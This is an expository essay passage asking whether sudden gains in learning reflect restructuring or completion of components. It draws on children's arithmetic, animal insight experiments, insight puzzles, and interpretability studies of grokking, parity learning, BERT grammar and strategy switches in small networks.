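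Giles and colleagues' model combines three basic operations: counting, comparing two numbers, and choosing what to do by a condition. The model is biased toward strategies that are simple, fast and accurate. With this bias alone, it starts by counting on from the first number, but children do not start this way. When the model first has to imitate a teacher using the sum strategy, it goes through the shortcut sum and counting on from the first number before it reaches the min strategy. But only one child in Siegler and Jenkins's study counted on from the first number, on six trials, all after discovering the min strategy.

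Shrager has since returned to children's arithmetic. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) trained a small neural network on counting from the start and introduced addition at various later points. The network could answer from memory or, when its confidence was low, count on its fingers with whatever counting skill it had so far. Accuracy on addition stayed flat at first, then rose rapidly while finger-counting became more frequent. After another short plateau, accuracy rose to nearly perfect and finger-counting died away.

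Rahman and Shrager attribute the rapid rise to better counting. This fits the conjunctive rule, because counting out a sum takes several steps and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. They varied when addition began but did not supply perfect counting from the start, which would have tested the explanation more directly. They also built the finger-counting strategy into the network, though they plan to have later versions discover strategies for themselves.

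## Whether completing a set of components counts as restructuring

When a child switches from the sum strategy to the min strategy on 2 + 9, the nine becomes the starting point for counting instead of a set of objects to count out. If restructuring means that the same elements take on different roles, this looks like restructuring. It also looks like completion, since the child may only have linked existing skills. Psychologists would disagree about the right description, partly because they mean several things by "restructuring".

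### Four meanings of restructuring

Gestalt psychologists understood restructuring as a change in how the parts of a problem depend on the whole. Max Wertheimer, a founder of the school, gave the example of finding a parallelogram's area. A pupil who can only measure rectangles can cut the triangle off one slanted end and move it to the other, making a rectangle with the same base and height. The triangle that made the figure hard to measure now fills the gap at the other end. Wertheimer called this productive thinking, in contrast to "structurally blind" thinking, which tends to prevent such changes, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary & Learning Outcomes*.

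Karl Duncker, another Gestalt psychologist, asked people to attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021) report in *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* that fewer people succeeded if they had first used the objects in their usual way.

Köhler saw a similar change in a chimpanzee called Chica. She needed a stick to reach some fruit, but the stick hung from the roof. She jumped for it again and again, and sometimes rested on a box where another chimpanzee, Tercera, was lying. As soon as Tercera got down, Chica dragged the box under the stick and climbed up. Köhler argued that Chica had until then seen the box only as a seat, because otherwise she would have pleaded with Tercera or pulled at her to get her off it. A behaviourist could reply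 that an occupied box and an empty box are simply different stimuli.

Later researchers described restructuring as a change in the solver's assumptions or in how the solver groups elements. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) ask why people get stuck on problems they eventually solve, since solving them shows they were able to all along. They argue that past experience leads people to represent the problem in a way that excludes the solution. People can get unstuck by dropping an assumption about what counts as a solution, or by breaking a familiar pattern into its parts.

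Knoblich and colleagues tested this with false matchstick equations that people had to correct by moving one stick. In IV = III + III, moving the upright stick to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III. In III = III + III, the solver has to turn the upright stick of the plus sign to get III = III = III, which breaks the school arithmetic assumptions that signs stay as they are and that an equation states a calculation. In XI = III + III, the solver has to slide one stick of the X to make a V, although the strokes of an X mean nothing separately. As predicted, the plus-sign and X problems were harder than the IV problem. The differences in difficulty disappeared when people met the same kinds of problem again, as expected if a changed representation stays changed.

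Shupe lists two further meanings of restructuring. Some researchers mean a shift of attention among the elements of a problem. Others, including the writer Arthur Koestler and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, mean a new combination of ideas. Norman Maier, who studied rats in mazes, defined insight in much the same way in 1929, as spontaneously combining two elements of past experience that had never occurred together. If a new combination is enough, every late connection counts as restructuring by definition.

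### Nine dots and four lines

The usual illustration of restructuring is a puzzle with nine dots in three rows of three. The solver has to draw four straight lines through all nine dots without lifting the pencil. People tend to keep their lines inside the square, where no solution exists. One solution starts at the top left, runs along the top row and continues one space beyond it. It then goes diagonally down through two dots to a point below the left-hand column, up that column, and diagonally to the bottom right. Two of the three turns are at places with no dot.

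Each meaning of restructuring suggests a different description of the change. The dots may stop looking like a square with an edge, or the solver may drop the assumption that lines must stay inside it or notice the empty space around it. The combination view fits less well, because it isn't obvious which two ideas the solver has joined.

Dropping the assumption is not enough, though. When the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people in 1981 that they had to go outside the square, most still failed. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne attribute the difficulty to an interaction between perception, earlier knowledge and the process of finding the lines. Even this standard example of restructuring may therefore follow something like the conjunctive rule. Solvers who restructure the problem by dropping the assumption will succeed soon afterwards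 if they have overcome every other difficulty, but otherwise they can still fail.

### An argument for keeping them apart

A simple argument says that completion and restructuring are different things:

1. Restructuring replaces a representation that the solver already had.
2. Completion adds a component, or a link between components, and leaves the rest as it was.
3. So completion is not restructuring.

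Restructuring becomes too broad a category if combining ideas is enough to qualify. Anyone who accepts that definition will reject the first premise, since two ideas can combine without replacing anything, but the definition also covers cases like one from Shupe. A tall person with a back injury can no longer reach the pancake mix on a high shelf. After a little thought, the person fetches a chair, climbs onto it and knocks the box down with a cane. Few people would call this a flash of insight, even if the person had never used a chair or a cane this way before. The person's first view of the problem left out the chair but did not rule it out, whereas the solver's first view of the nine-dot problem does rule out the solution.

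Logicians similarly call reasoning monotonic if new information can only add conclusions, and non-monotonic if it can also force someone to withdraw old ones. *A new model of insight as non-monotonic problem solving* applies these terms to insight and cites evidence that people have weaker "aha" experiences when they solve problems monotonically. This supports the first premise, because people seem to experience adding to a view differently from giving one up.

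Some combinations both complete a set of components and change how one of them is understood. In the story of Archimedes in the bath, he connects the rising water with the problem of finding a crown's volume. He had seen the rise as a side effect of getting into the bath, and now he sees it as a way to measure volume.

The second premise seems to fail for the pigeons that Epstein and colleagues trained. During the test, the box changed roles, from something to push to something to stand on. However, the bird had already learned both roles and used them in turn as the scene changed. Someone who carries a chair to a table and then sits on it has not come to see the chair differently. The bird would have restructured the problem if it had begun to treat the distant box as something to stand on and had pushed it for that reason. In some tests, pigeons also pushed a box they could not stand on,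 which makes this unlikely, at least for those birds.

In a test that Köhler gave the young chimpanzee Koko, a box changed its role while the components stayed the same. Some fruit lay on the ground out of reach, a stick hung too high on a wall, and the box stood to one side. Koko dragged the box straight towards the stick, but as he passed the fruit he turned aside and used the box to rake it in. The next day he pushed the box towards the fruit and climbed on it, although the fruit was on the ground, and then stretched for the stick without using the box. When Köhler hung the fruit where the stick had been, Koko quickly fetched the box and climbed up. He could still use the box as a step, but Köhler thought the nearby fruit had attracted Koko so strongly that he could no longer connect the box with the stick.

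### Locks, jigsaws and a chessboard

The argument is easier to judge with cases in which a new component and a change of roles can come apart.

| Event | Does a new component arrive? | Do the other elements change roles? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the last digit of a lock | Yes | No |
| Someone fits the last piece of a jigsaw | Yes | Usually not |
| An ambiguous figure flips | No | Yes |
| Someone solves a domino puzzle by using the colours of the squares | Yes | Yes |

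A four-digit combination lock stays shut with three digits right, just as it does with none right, and opens as soon as the fourth is correct. The change is sudden, but it is purely a case of completion because the first three digits do the same job before and after.

The last piece of a jigsaw normally fills a hole in a picture that is already clear. But if a large blue area looks like sky until the last piece adds the hull of a boat, the viewer then reinterprets the area as water. Fitting the piece causes this restructuring, but the two are still different events.

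The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, shows that restructuring can happen without a new component. As a person looks at it, the face that seemed nearest suddenly seems farthest away, though the drawing has not changed. The Gestalt psychologists compared insight to such flips. The comparison is imperfect, because the flip solves no problem and the cube soon flips back.

The hardest case for the argument is a last component that is itself a new way of encoding the problem. One example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Someone who ignores the colours can try arrangements for hours. Counting the squares by colour shows that no arrangement works, because each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour,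 which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

A solver may already know how to count and how dominoes lie on the board, and lack only the idea of classifying the squares by colour. This late component also changes the role of everything else, because squares that had been interchangeable now belong to two kinds, and each domino covers one of each. Completion and restructuring happen together here, so the argument's conclusion is too strong, although completion does not always involve restructuring.

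Restructuring may even work by simplifying the solver's model of a problem. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg describe a theory in which the brain keeps improving this model while the solver is stuck. With no new information coming in, it can do this only by making the model simpler. They point to brain activity in resting rats that resembles what the theory would predict. If some insights arise this way, they differ from completing a set of components, because the solver gains no component.

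Learning the min strategy, which is to add by counting up from the larger number, may or may not involve restructuring. A child who solves 2 + 9 by saying "ten, eleven" may have only dropped a repeated count, as the program SCADS does, and may still see the numbers as before. But the child may instead have come to see nine as a position on the number line, which would be restructuring.

### Sudden solutions without restructuring

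Epstein and colleagues used the pigeons to argue that a sudden, direct and continuous solution is no evidence that the solver has restructured the problem, because separately trained behaviours can produce such a solution.

Köhler had already answered an older argument of this kind, which held that an ape makes many chance movements and learns to repeat the sequences that happen to succeed. He replied that the ape's behaviour would then not depend on the layout of the scene. In one test, he tied fruit halfway along a string that ran at a slant from the bars of the cage to a heavy stone. The ape had to pass the string from hand to hand along the bars until the fruit came within reach. The apes that worked with the string either pulled straight along it or moved it sideways in the right direction. Köhler would have expected random movements to include directions in between, but none of the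 apes tried one.

This reply does not work against Epstein, because his account does not start from random movements. In automatic chaining, the layout guides the whole performance, even if the bird never restructures anything.

Epstein's argument shows that the three marks do not establish restructuring, but "no evidence" is too strong. How much the marks count as evidence depends on how often they appear without restructuring. Suppose that one solution in five involves restructuring, and that 90 per cent of those solutions show the marks. If only 10 per cent of the other solutions show them, the chance that a solution with the marks involves restructuring is 69 per cent. If 60 per cent of the others show them, the chance is only 27 per cent. The marks are therefore weak evidence of restructuring in an animal that has learned every component, and stronger evidence in one that is known to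 have lacked them.

The argument also leaves open whether Sultan restructured his problem. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg argue that insight describes a solution rather than a problem, since people can also solve any so-called insight problem by step-by-step analysis. They also reject the idea that learned associations rule out insight, because restructuring may be a reorganisation of old experience. On their view, explaining the pigeons' behaviour through associations doesn't by itself show that the birds did no restructuring.

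Weisberg has made a similar deflationary case about people. He and others examined the histories of artistic and scientific works and found gradual changes to earlier ideas. Knoblich and colleagues accept this account for long creative projects, but not for their matchstick problems, which people solved with a single move in seconds or minutes. Gradual change does not explain why some of these moves took much longer to find than others. Their own account is also indirect. They inferred the constraints from what people know about arithmetic, and they acknowledge having no independent evidence that people store this knowledge as constraints.

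Weisberg later proposed a theory that includes restructuring. In this theory, the solver begins with familiar methods, then tries rules of thumb, and may consciously restructure the problem using new information. Unconscious restructuring occurs only if the solver gets stuck. Stuyck tested parts of the theory with 42 people and 70 word puzzles, where the solver has to find one word that goes with each of three others. People reported restructuring more often before insight solutions than before other solutions, but restructuring seemed to be a general problem-solving skill. People could also have an insight without getting stuck first.

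Bilalić, Graf and colleagues argue in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* that restructuring may not always be sudden. So restructuring and its outward signs, such as suddenness, can each occur without the other.

Researchers therefore need evidence of the representation itself, or they will infer restructuring from a sudden solution and then use it to explain that solution. Brain recordings could provide such evidence. *Neuroscientists discover how "aha" moments rewire the brain to enhance memory* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which "aha" solutions to visual problems came with reorganised activity in the visual cortex. This is more direct evidence of the representation than solution times are. But activity there might also change when someone first makes sense of a picture, without giving up an earlier interpretation.

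### A single attempt and weeks of learning

Insight researchers usually study a single attempt at a problem, whereas children's strategies develop over weeks and a network's abilities over thousands of training steps. The curves can have the same shape because sudden onset is defined relative to the learning that came before it, but the underlying changes may be quite different. According to Knoblich and colleagues, a new representation activates useful knowledge already in the solver's memory. Over weeks of practice, a learner can also gain new knowledge. Similarly, training changes a language model's weights, but answering a question normally does not.

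One of Köhler's chimpanzees, an adult called Tschego, spent hours reaching uselessly for food behind a box or sitting quietly. Then, apparently afraid of losing the food, she seized the box and pushed it aside. She could presumably have pushed it at any time, so her long failure was probably not due to a missing component skill.

A sudden discovery can also be one step in gradual learning. In the matchstick experiments, what people discovered in one attempt made later problems easier. Each child likewise first used the min strategy on a particular trial, even if they adopted it slowly. Researchers can therefore search a slow learning curve for the attempt on which the learner's view of the problem changed.

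Such an attempt may not exist in a neural network, where thousands of small adjustments can gradually turn one representation into another. This could still be restructuring, since the definition requires a replacement but does not specify how quickly it must happen. But it would differ from a person's experience of suddenly seeing the answer, and comparisons with insight would have to concern the first and last representations rather than the moment of change.

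### One word for two capacities

Shupe doubts that research on animals can reveal anything about insight in people. For a useful comparison, researchers need a way to recognise insight in people, a way to recognise it in animals, and good reason to think both methods identify the same capacity. To show what can go wrong, Shupe invents the term "visi-sodic memory", which means vision in humans and memory of past events in other animals. A researcher could test for it in people and in snakes, but would learn nothing by comparing the results. Shupe thinks the term "insight" has a milder form of the same problem.

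Many researchers who study people think associations may produce insight, while those who study animals usually rule this out. The pancake example satisfies Thorpe's definition of insight, although it involves no impasse, restructuring or "aha" feeling. Shupe thinks most of the celebrated animal successes are similar, and recommends studying them as means–end reasoning rather than as insight.

Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who studies animal cognition, reached a related conclusion. In 2012 she called the "aha" experience the acid test of insight in people, a test no animal can take. Shupe also cites her earlier argument that researchers have mistaken "insight", an everyday concept, for a single mental capacity and should study the processes behind it. She points to research on language, where scientists made progress when they stopped asking whether animals can learn language and began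 to study the abilities that contribute to it, such as vocal learning in songbirds.

Both objections are stronger against "insight" than against "restructuring". Restructuring, a change in the roles of a problem's elements, is a process, so looking for it fits Shettleworth's advice. It can also be defined without mentioning species or feelings, which is what Shupe asks of a capacity that people and animals might share. Shupe even treats restructuring separately from feeling when arguing that the pancake solver's first view did not exclude the chair. In principle, we could also ask whether a crow's first view of a problem excluded anything.

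Byrne, in *Evolving Insight*, defines insight as mental representation and computation. This avoids an arbitrary split between people and animals, but it is too broad to be useful because it would also include the pancake solver, who represents the shelf and works out what to do.

Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg are more optimistic about testing animals. They suggest letting an animal struggle with a problem, then suddenly showing it the solution and recording its response. In people, the pupils widen just before an insight, and researchers have also found signs of insight in heart rate and grip strength. Shupe objects that an animal excited by understanding a problem may look much like one excited by the prospect of food. Even a clear sign of surprise would not show that the animal had restructured the problem, because a solution can also surprise an animal that had no earlier view of the problem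 to give up.

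## Telling restructuring from completion inside a neural network

Pupil width and signs of surprise are at best indirect evidence of how an animal represents a problem. Researchers can study a neural network much more directly, by measuring and changing the activity inside checkpoints from before and after an ability suddenly appears. The results should differ depending on whether the ability came from completion or restructuring.

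| Question | If the change was completion | If it was restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers detect the components before the onset? | Yes, all of them or all but the last | Perhaps not, but they can detect an older solution |
| Do the components keep their function and place afterwards? | Yes | Some take on different functions |
| Does supplying the missing component bring the onset forward? | Yes | Only if it also changes the representation or weakens the old one |
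| Did the change displace an earlier working solution? | No | Yes |
| Do representations of already solved inputs change? | Hardly | Yes |
| Do the errors change in kind? | Errors due to the missing part disappear and the others remain | New kinds of error replace the old ones |

### How each test can mislead

To detect a component, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that reads a piece of information from the network's activity. A probe may find information that the network does not use, so researchers must also remove the information and see whether the output changes. A component can also look almost absent even when the network could learn it quickly, because unfinished parts hold each other back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive their measures of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages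 of training. Such measures can miss whatever the network relied on earlier.

Removing a component can give misleading results when the network has several copies of it, as with the induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only 1 per cent, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. They had to switch off all the other heads to see what each one could do. A function can also move from one head to another without any change in method, so such a move is weak evidence of restructuring.

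Supplying a component may speed up learning just because any trained part helps the network. Fittschen and colleagues controlled for this by also copying random heads. The supplied component may also be a new way of encoding the problem, like the colours of the squares in the domino puzzle. In that case, an earlier onset fits both restructuring and completion.

An old solution may disappear because the network no longer needs it, long after the new one has taken over. Its disappearance then has nothing to do with the ability's onset. Representations also drift throughout training, so researchers should compare the change around the onset with the change over an equally long period at another point in training.

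Errors help distinguish restructuring from completion when researchers know which inputs need the missing part. In Minniti and colleagues' two-parity task, the half-trained network guessed only on inputs where the missing parity mattered, as expected under completion. But a connection that forms late can also change the kind of error a network makes, as happened when Yuan's model learned to combine functions.

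### Sums on a circle

The best-understood case is an example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112, subtracting 113 from any total that reached it. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs (epochs), its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

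The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, so that adding becomes turning. It uses five such circles. For numbers a and b, it scores each possible answer c by adding up five waves:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every wave equals 1 at the right answer. If the waves are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2. A single wave with k = 1 would give that wrong answer 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1.

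Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing waves from the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They then made similar removals at earlier checkpoints.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Loss using only the five waves | Loss on training pairs without the five waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
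| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The last column is the best evidence of restructuring, because it shows the network changing its method for problems it had already solved. Throughout circuit formation, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly but relied more and more on the circles to do so. A network can memorise sums while treating the 113 numbers as unrelated labels, whereas on the circles each number has a definite distance from every other.

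The new circuit formed gradually, and the jump came only during cleanup, when the network removed its memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from that solution, which only adds noise on a new pair and so hides the general circuit's answer. Cook and Fowler's first pigeon failed similarly when its habit of pushing interfered with climbing. The network's sudden improvement therefore depended on losing the old solution as well as building the new one.

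Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, pushed the networks to lose the memorised solution. The general circuit does the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, the delay between success on those pairs and success on new ones disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the theory that the two circuits compete correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution again. A theory in which the network simply collects components would give no reason to expect this.

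Nanda and colleagues could not use their measures to predict when the jump would happen. They also needed to examine the finished network to learn which five waves to look for.

### Whether the representation jumps too

Several studies from 2026 track broader properties of the representation during grokking, and they disagree about the timing. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's internal activity varies. It stayed high for most of training, then collapsed shortly before the jump in every run, most strongly in the deepest layer. When the researchers induced the collapse early, dimensionality halved after about 2,300 steps and grokking followed at about 6,800. This supports a causal link, though the intervention may have had other effects.

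*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports continuous change in how a network organises its examples. On several measures of this organisation, the training and test curves moved together throughout, even while test accuracy lagged behind and then jumped.

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that part of the change comes after the jump. On modular addition, Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding, the table of numbers that represents the inputs. Effective rank is another estimate of how many directions matter. Two networks with different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 at the jump. After much longer training, the first still had a rank of about 42, but the second had fallen to about 12. This compression came at least 10,000 steps after the jump, so a researcher who compared the networks only at the jump would have missed the difference.

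The delay also depended on the architecture. A transformer had completed 87 per cent of its compression by the time of the jump, but 25 per cent when Truong added layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activity, and changed nothing else. Truong cites another measure, based on waves like those in Nanda's network, that settled on average about 1,700 steps before the jump. So whether the representation changed "at the onset" depends on which property the researcher measures.

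A collapse doesn't guarantee grokking, either. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a related measure of how widely activity spreads over different directions. In some simple networks without attention, this measure collapsed but grokking never followed. These broad measures can show that a representation has become simpler, but to show that its elements have new roles, researchers need to work out what the representation does, as Nanda and colleagues did.

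*AlignSAE* (2025) comes closer to this with questions that take two steps to answer. It uses a tool that sorts a model's activity into slots, each intended to hold one concept. At epoch 10, before accuracy on new questions jumped, the concept for the intermediate step was in its own slot only 38.4 per cent of the time, and the evidence for it was spread over several slots. By epoch 40, after the jump, the figure was 100 per cent. This looks like a reorganisation of information that was already present. But the tool creates the slots, so the model itself may never have used the concepts in that separate form.

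### Parity with nothing to replace

A long plateau can also hide progress when there is no older solution to displace. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to find the parity of a few relevant bits among many irrelevant ones, such as three bits out of 50. The networks received fresh random examples at every step, so they could not succeed by memorising. For most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

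Three findings suggest that the networks did not find the right bits by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have succeeded almost at once, but none of a million did. The timing of success also depended much more on a network's starting weights than on which examples it saw. During the plateau, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values.

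Barak and colleagues explain the plateau exactly for a simplified network. Suppose there are 300 bits in three groups of 100, with one relevant bit in each group. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums. All the weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone, while each relevant weight w grows at a speed equal to the product of the other two:

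dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

The network is always right once each relevant weight, w, exceeds the other 99 in its group combined, at t = 0.99. But its accuracy does not reach 51 per cent until w passes 3, at t = 0.67, so about two thirds of the learning time passes with no visible progress. With groups of 10,000 bits, the proportion is about 97 per cent.

The relevant weights serve the same function throughout training. This is closer to completion than to restructuring, although the components grow together and no single component is completed last. When Barak and colleagues instead reused a small set of examples, the networks first fitted those examples and only later generalised to new ones, a delay known as grokking. Learning the same task can therefore involve replacing a memorised solution or not, depending on whether the training data allow the network to memorise.

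Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a more general account of learning in stages. A saddle is a point where the loss is flat but can still fall in some direction, so learning slows near one. They show that the best solution for a small network reappears as a saddle in a larger one. The larger network can behave for a while as if it had one working unit, then move quickly to a solution with two, and so on. A unit is a neuron, an attention head or a similar part, depending on the architecture.

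Linear networks, which only multiply and add, learn in abrupt steps. Each step adds a new pattern and keeps the earlier ones, starting with the strongest pattern in the data. If weights start at size ε and the second pattern is half as strong as the first, the second has reached only about √ε when the first is fully learned. For ε = 0.0001, that is 0.01.

In other networks, a new unit may also change what the old ones do. For example, some networks build their output from straight pieces joined at bends. The best fit with two bends may not include the bend from the best one-bend fit, so the first bend may have to move when the second appears. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of working units can grow by one at a time, but they do not prove that the existing units keep their functions. A loss that falls in steps is therefore consistent with both completion and restructuring.

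### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for a component of grammatical ability in BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured how well these links matched the grammar of newspaper sentences.

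The match improved abruptly in every run. The model began to improve sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, only afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and both also appeared on continuous measures.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the links were necessary by adding a term to the loss that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs of each kind after 100,000 steps.

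| Attention to related words | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Punished throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Punished for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the links are necessary for complex grammar, but the sizes of the effects support only a narrower claim. Suppressing the links for a long time removed 7 of the 24 points by which the normal model beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the links improved word prediction early on but harmed the model later, and did not improve its final grammar score.

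When the links were suppressed, models began to improve through a rival strategy at about 6,000 steps, perhaps by using all the surrounding words with less regard to their position. Brief suppression made the links form sooner and more strongly once it ended, but if suppression continued after the rival strategy took hold, the links never improved abruptly. If the links had merely been missing, the models should still have been able to learn them. The rival strategy seems to have blocked them, which is closer to the impasse that theories of restructuring describe. However, these experiments do not show that normal training displaces the rival strategy.

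Observation alone would have been misleading, because across runs with different random starts, models with stronger grammatical links were not better at language. Removing the links from a finished model would not have settled the matter either, since they may be left over from early training and other parts may have come to depend on them.

### A switch from motion to colour

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 people with 99 networks on a task that can be solved in two ways. People watched a cloud of coloured moving dots and pressed one of two keys. At first only the direction of motion predicted the right key, and on some trials the motion was hard to make out. Later, without announcement, the colour predicted it too.

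Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as sudden if accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than it did for anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 people switched suddenly, after an average of 130 trials, as did 46 networks, after an average of 175. Around the switch, accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 62 to 83 per cent in people and from 66 to 86 per cent in networks. Afterwards, 39 of the 49 people reported that they had used the colour.

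Each network had only four adjustable numbers. Its choice was the sign of

g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise,

where x_m and x_c are the motion and colour inputs. Each input passes through a weight w and a gate g, and a penalty pushes the gates towards zero. While colour was useless, its gate stayed shut. But random noise in training had given some networks a large colour weight, which had no effect on behaviour. When colour became useful, this weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others.

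The training rule explains why the weight mattered. Leaving out the noise, the colour gate opens only if

|w_c| × 0.22 × error > 0.07,

where 0.22 is the average strength of the colour input, the error is the gap between the network's output and the right answer, and 0.07 is the penalty. With an error of 0.5, the weight has to exceed 0.64, which lies between the two averages. When Löwe and colleagues gave new networks the weights typical of those that switched, the share that switched rose from 46.5 to 70.7 per cent. They call the weight "silent knowledge", but it arose before colour predicted anything, so it was a lucky starting point rather than knowledge of the rule.

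So far this resembles completion, with a weight already in place and a gate that opens late. But the networks that switched also came to rely less on the old strategy. Their average colour gate rose from about 0 to 0.7, while their motion gate fell from 0.5 to 0.2. In the other networks, the motion gate hardly changed. The gates apply to every trial, so the networks that switched also changed how they handled the easy trials they had already been getting right. People who switched answered faster than the rest, averaged over all levels of difficulty (676 against 799 milliseconds). This suggests that they too used colour on easy trials, though they may have kept using motion as well.

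Löwe and colleagues say the model has no restructuring mechanism but shows fast restructuring of a representation. Both can be true because ordinary gradual training can replace one way of using the inputs with another. The model's resemblance to people depended on the kind of penalty. With another common penalty, or none, the networks did not vary in the same way in whether and when they switched.

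### The cases side by side

Modular addition, BERT's grammar and the colour switch are mixed cases, but the old and new solutions interact differently in each. In modular addition, the network built the new solution alongside the old one, then lost the old one. In the colour switch, one strategy weakened as the other grew. In BERT, a rival strategy could prevent the component from forming. Few of these studies examined inputs the network had already solved or the kinds of errors it made, which leaves gaps in the two columns that could best separate restructuring from a late component.

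| Case | Components detectable before onset | Keep function and place | Supplying a component helps | Older solution displaced | Solved inputs handled differently | Errors change in kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes, in hindsight | Yes, in the new circuit | Untested | Yes | Yes | Too few left to tell | Mixed |
| Parity with fresh examples | Yes | Yes | Untested | No, there was none | None solved before | No, guessing just stops | Closest to completion |
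| Grammar in BERT | Yes | Varies between runs | Early gains only | Competition, but no proven displacement | Untested | Untested | Mixed, mainly a late component |
| Colour switch in networks | Yes, the colour weight | Yes, but motion loses influence | Yes, more networks switch | Yes, largely | Yes | Probably, as motion matters less | Mixed |
| Induction head | Partly formed | At first, though some heads later change roles | Yes, the plateau shrinks or disappears | No, the network refines its choice between labels | Untested | No, wrong choices just disappear | Completion |
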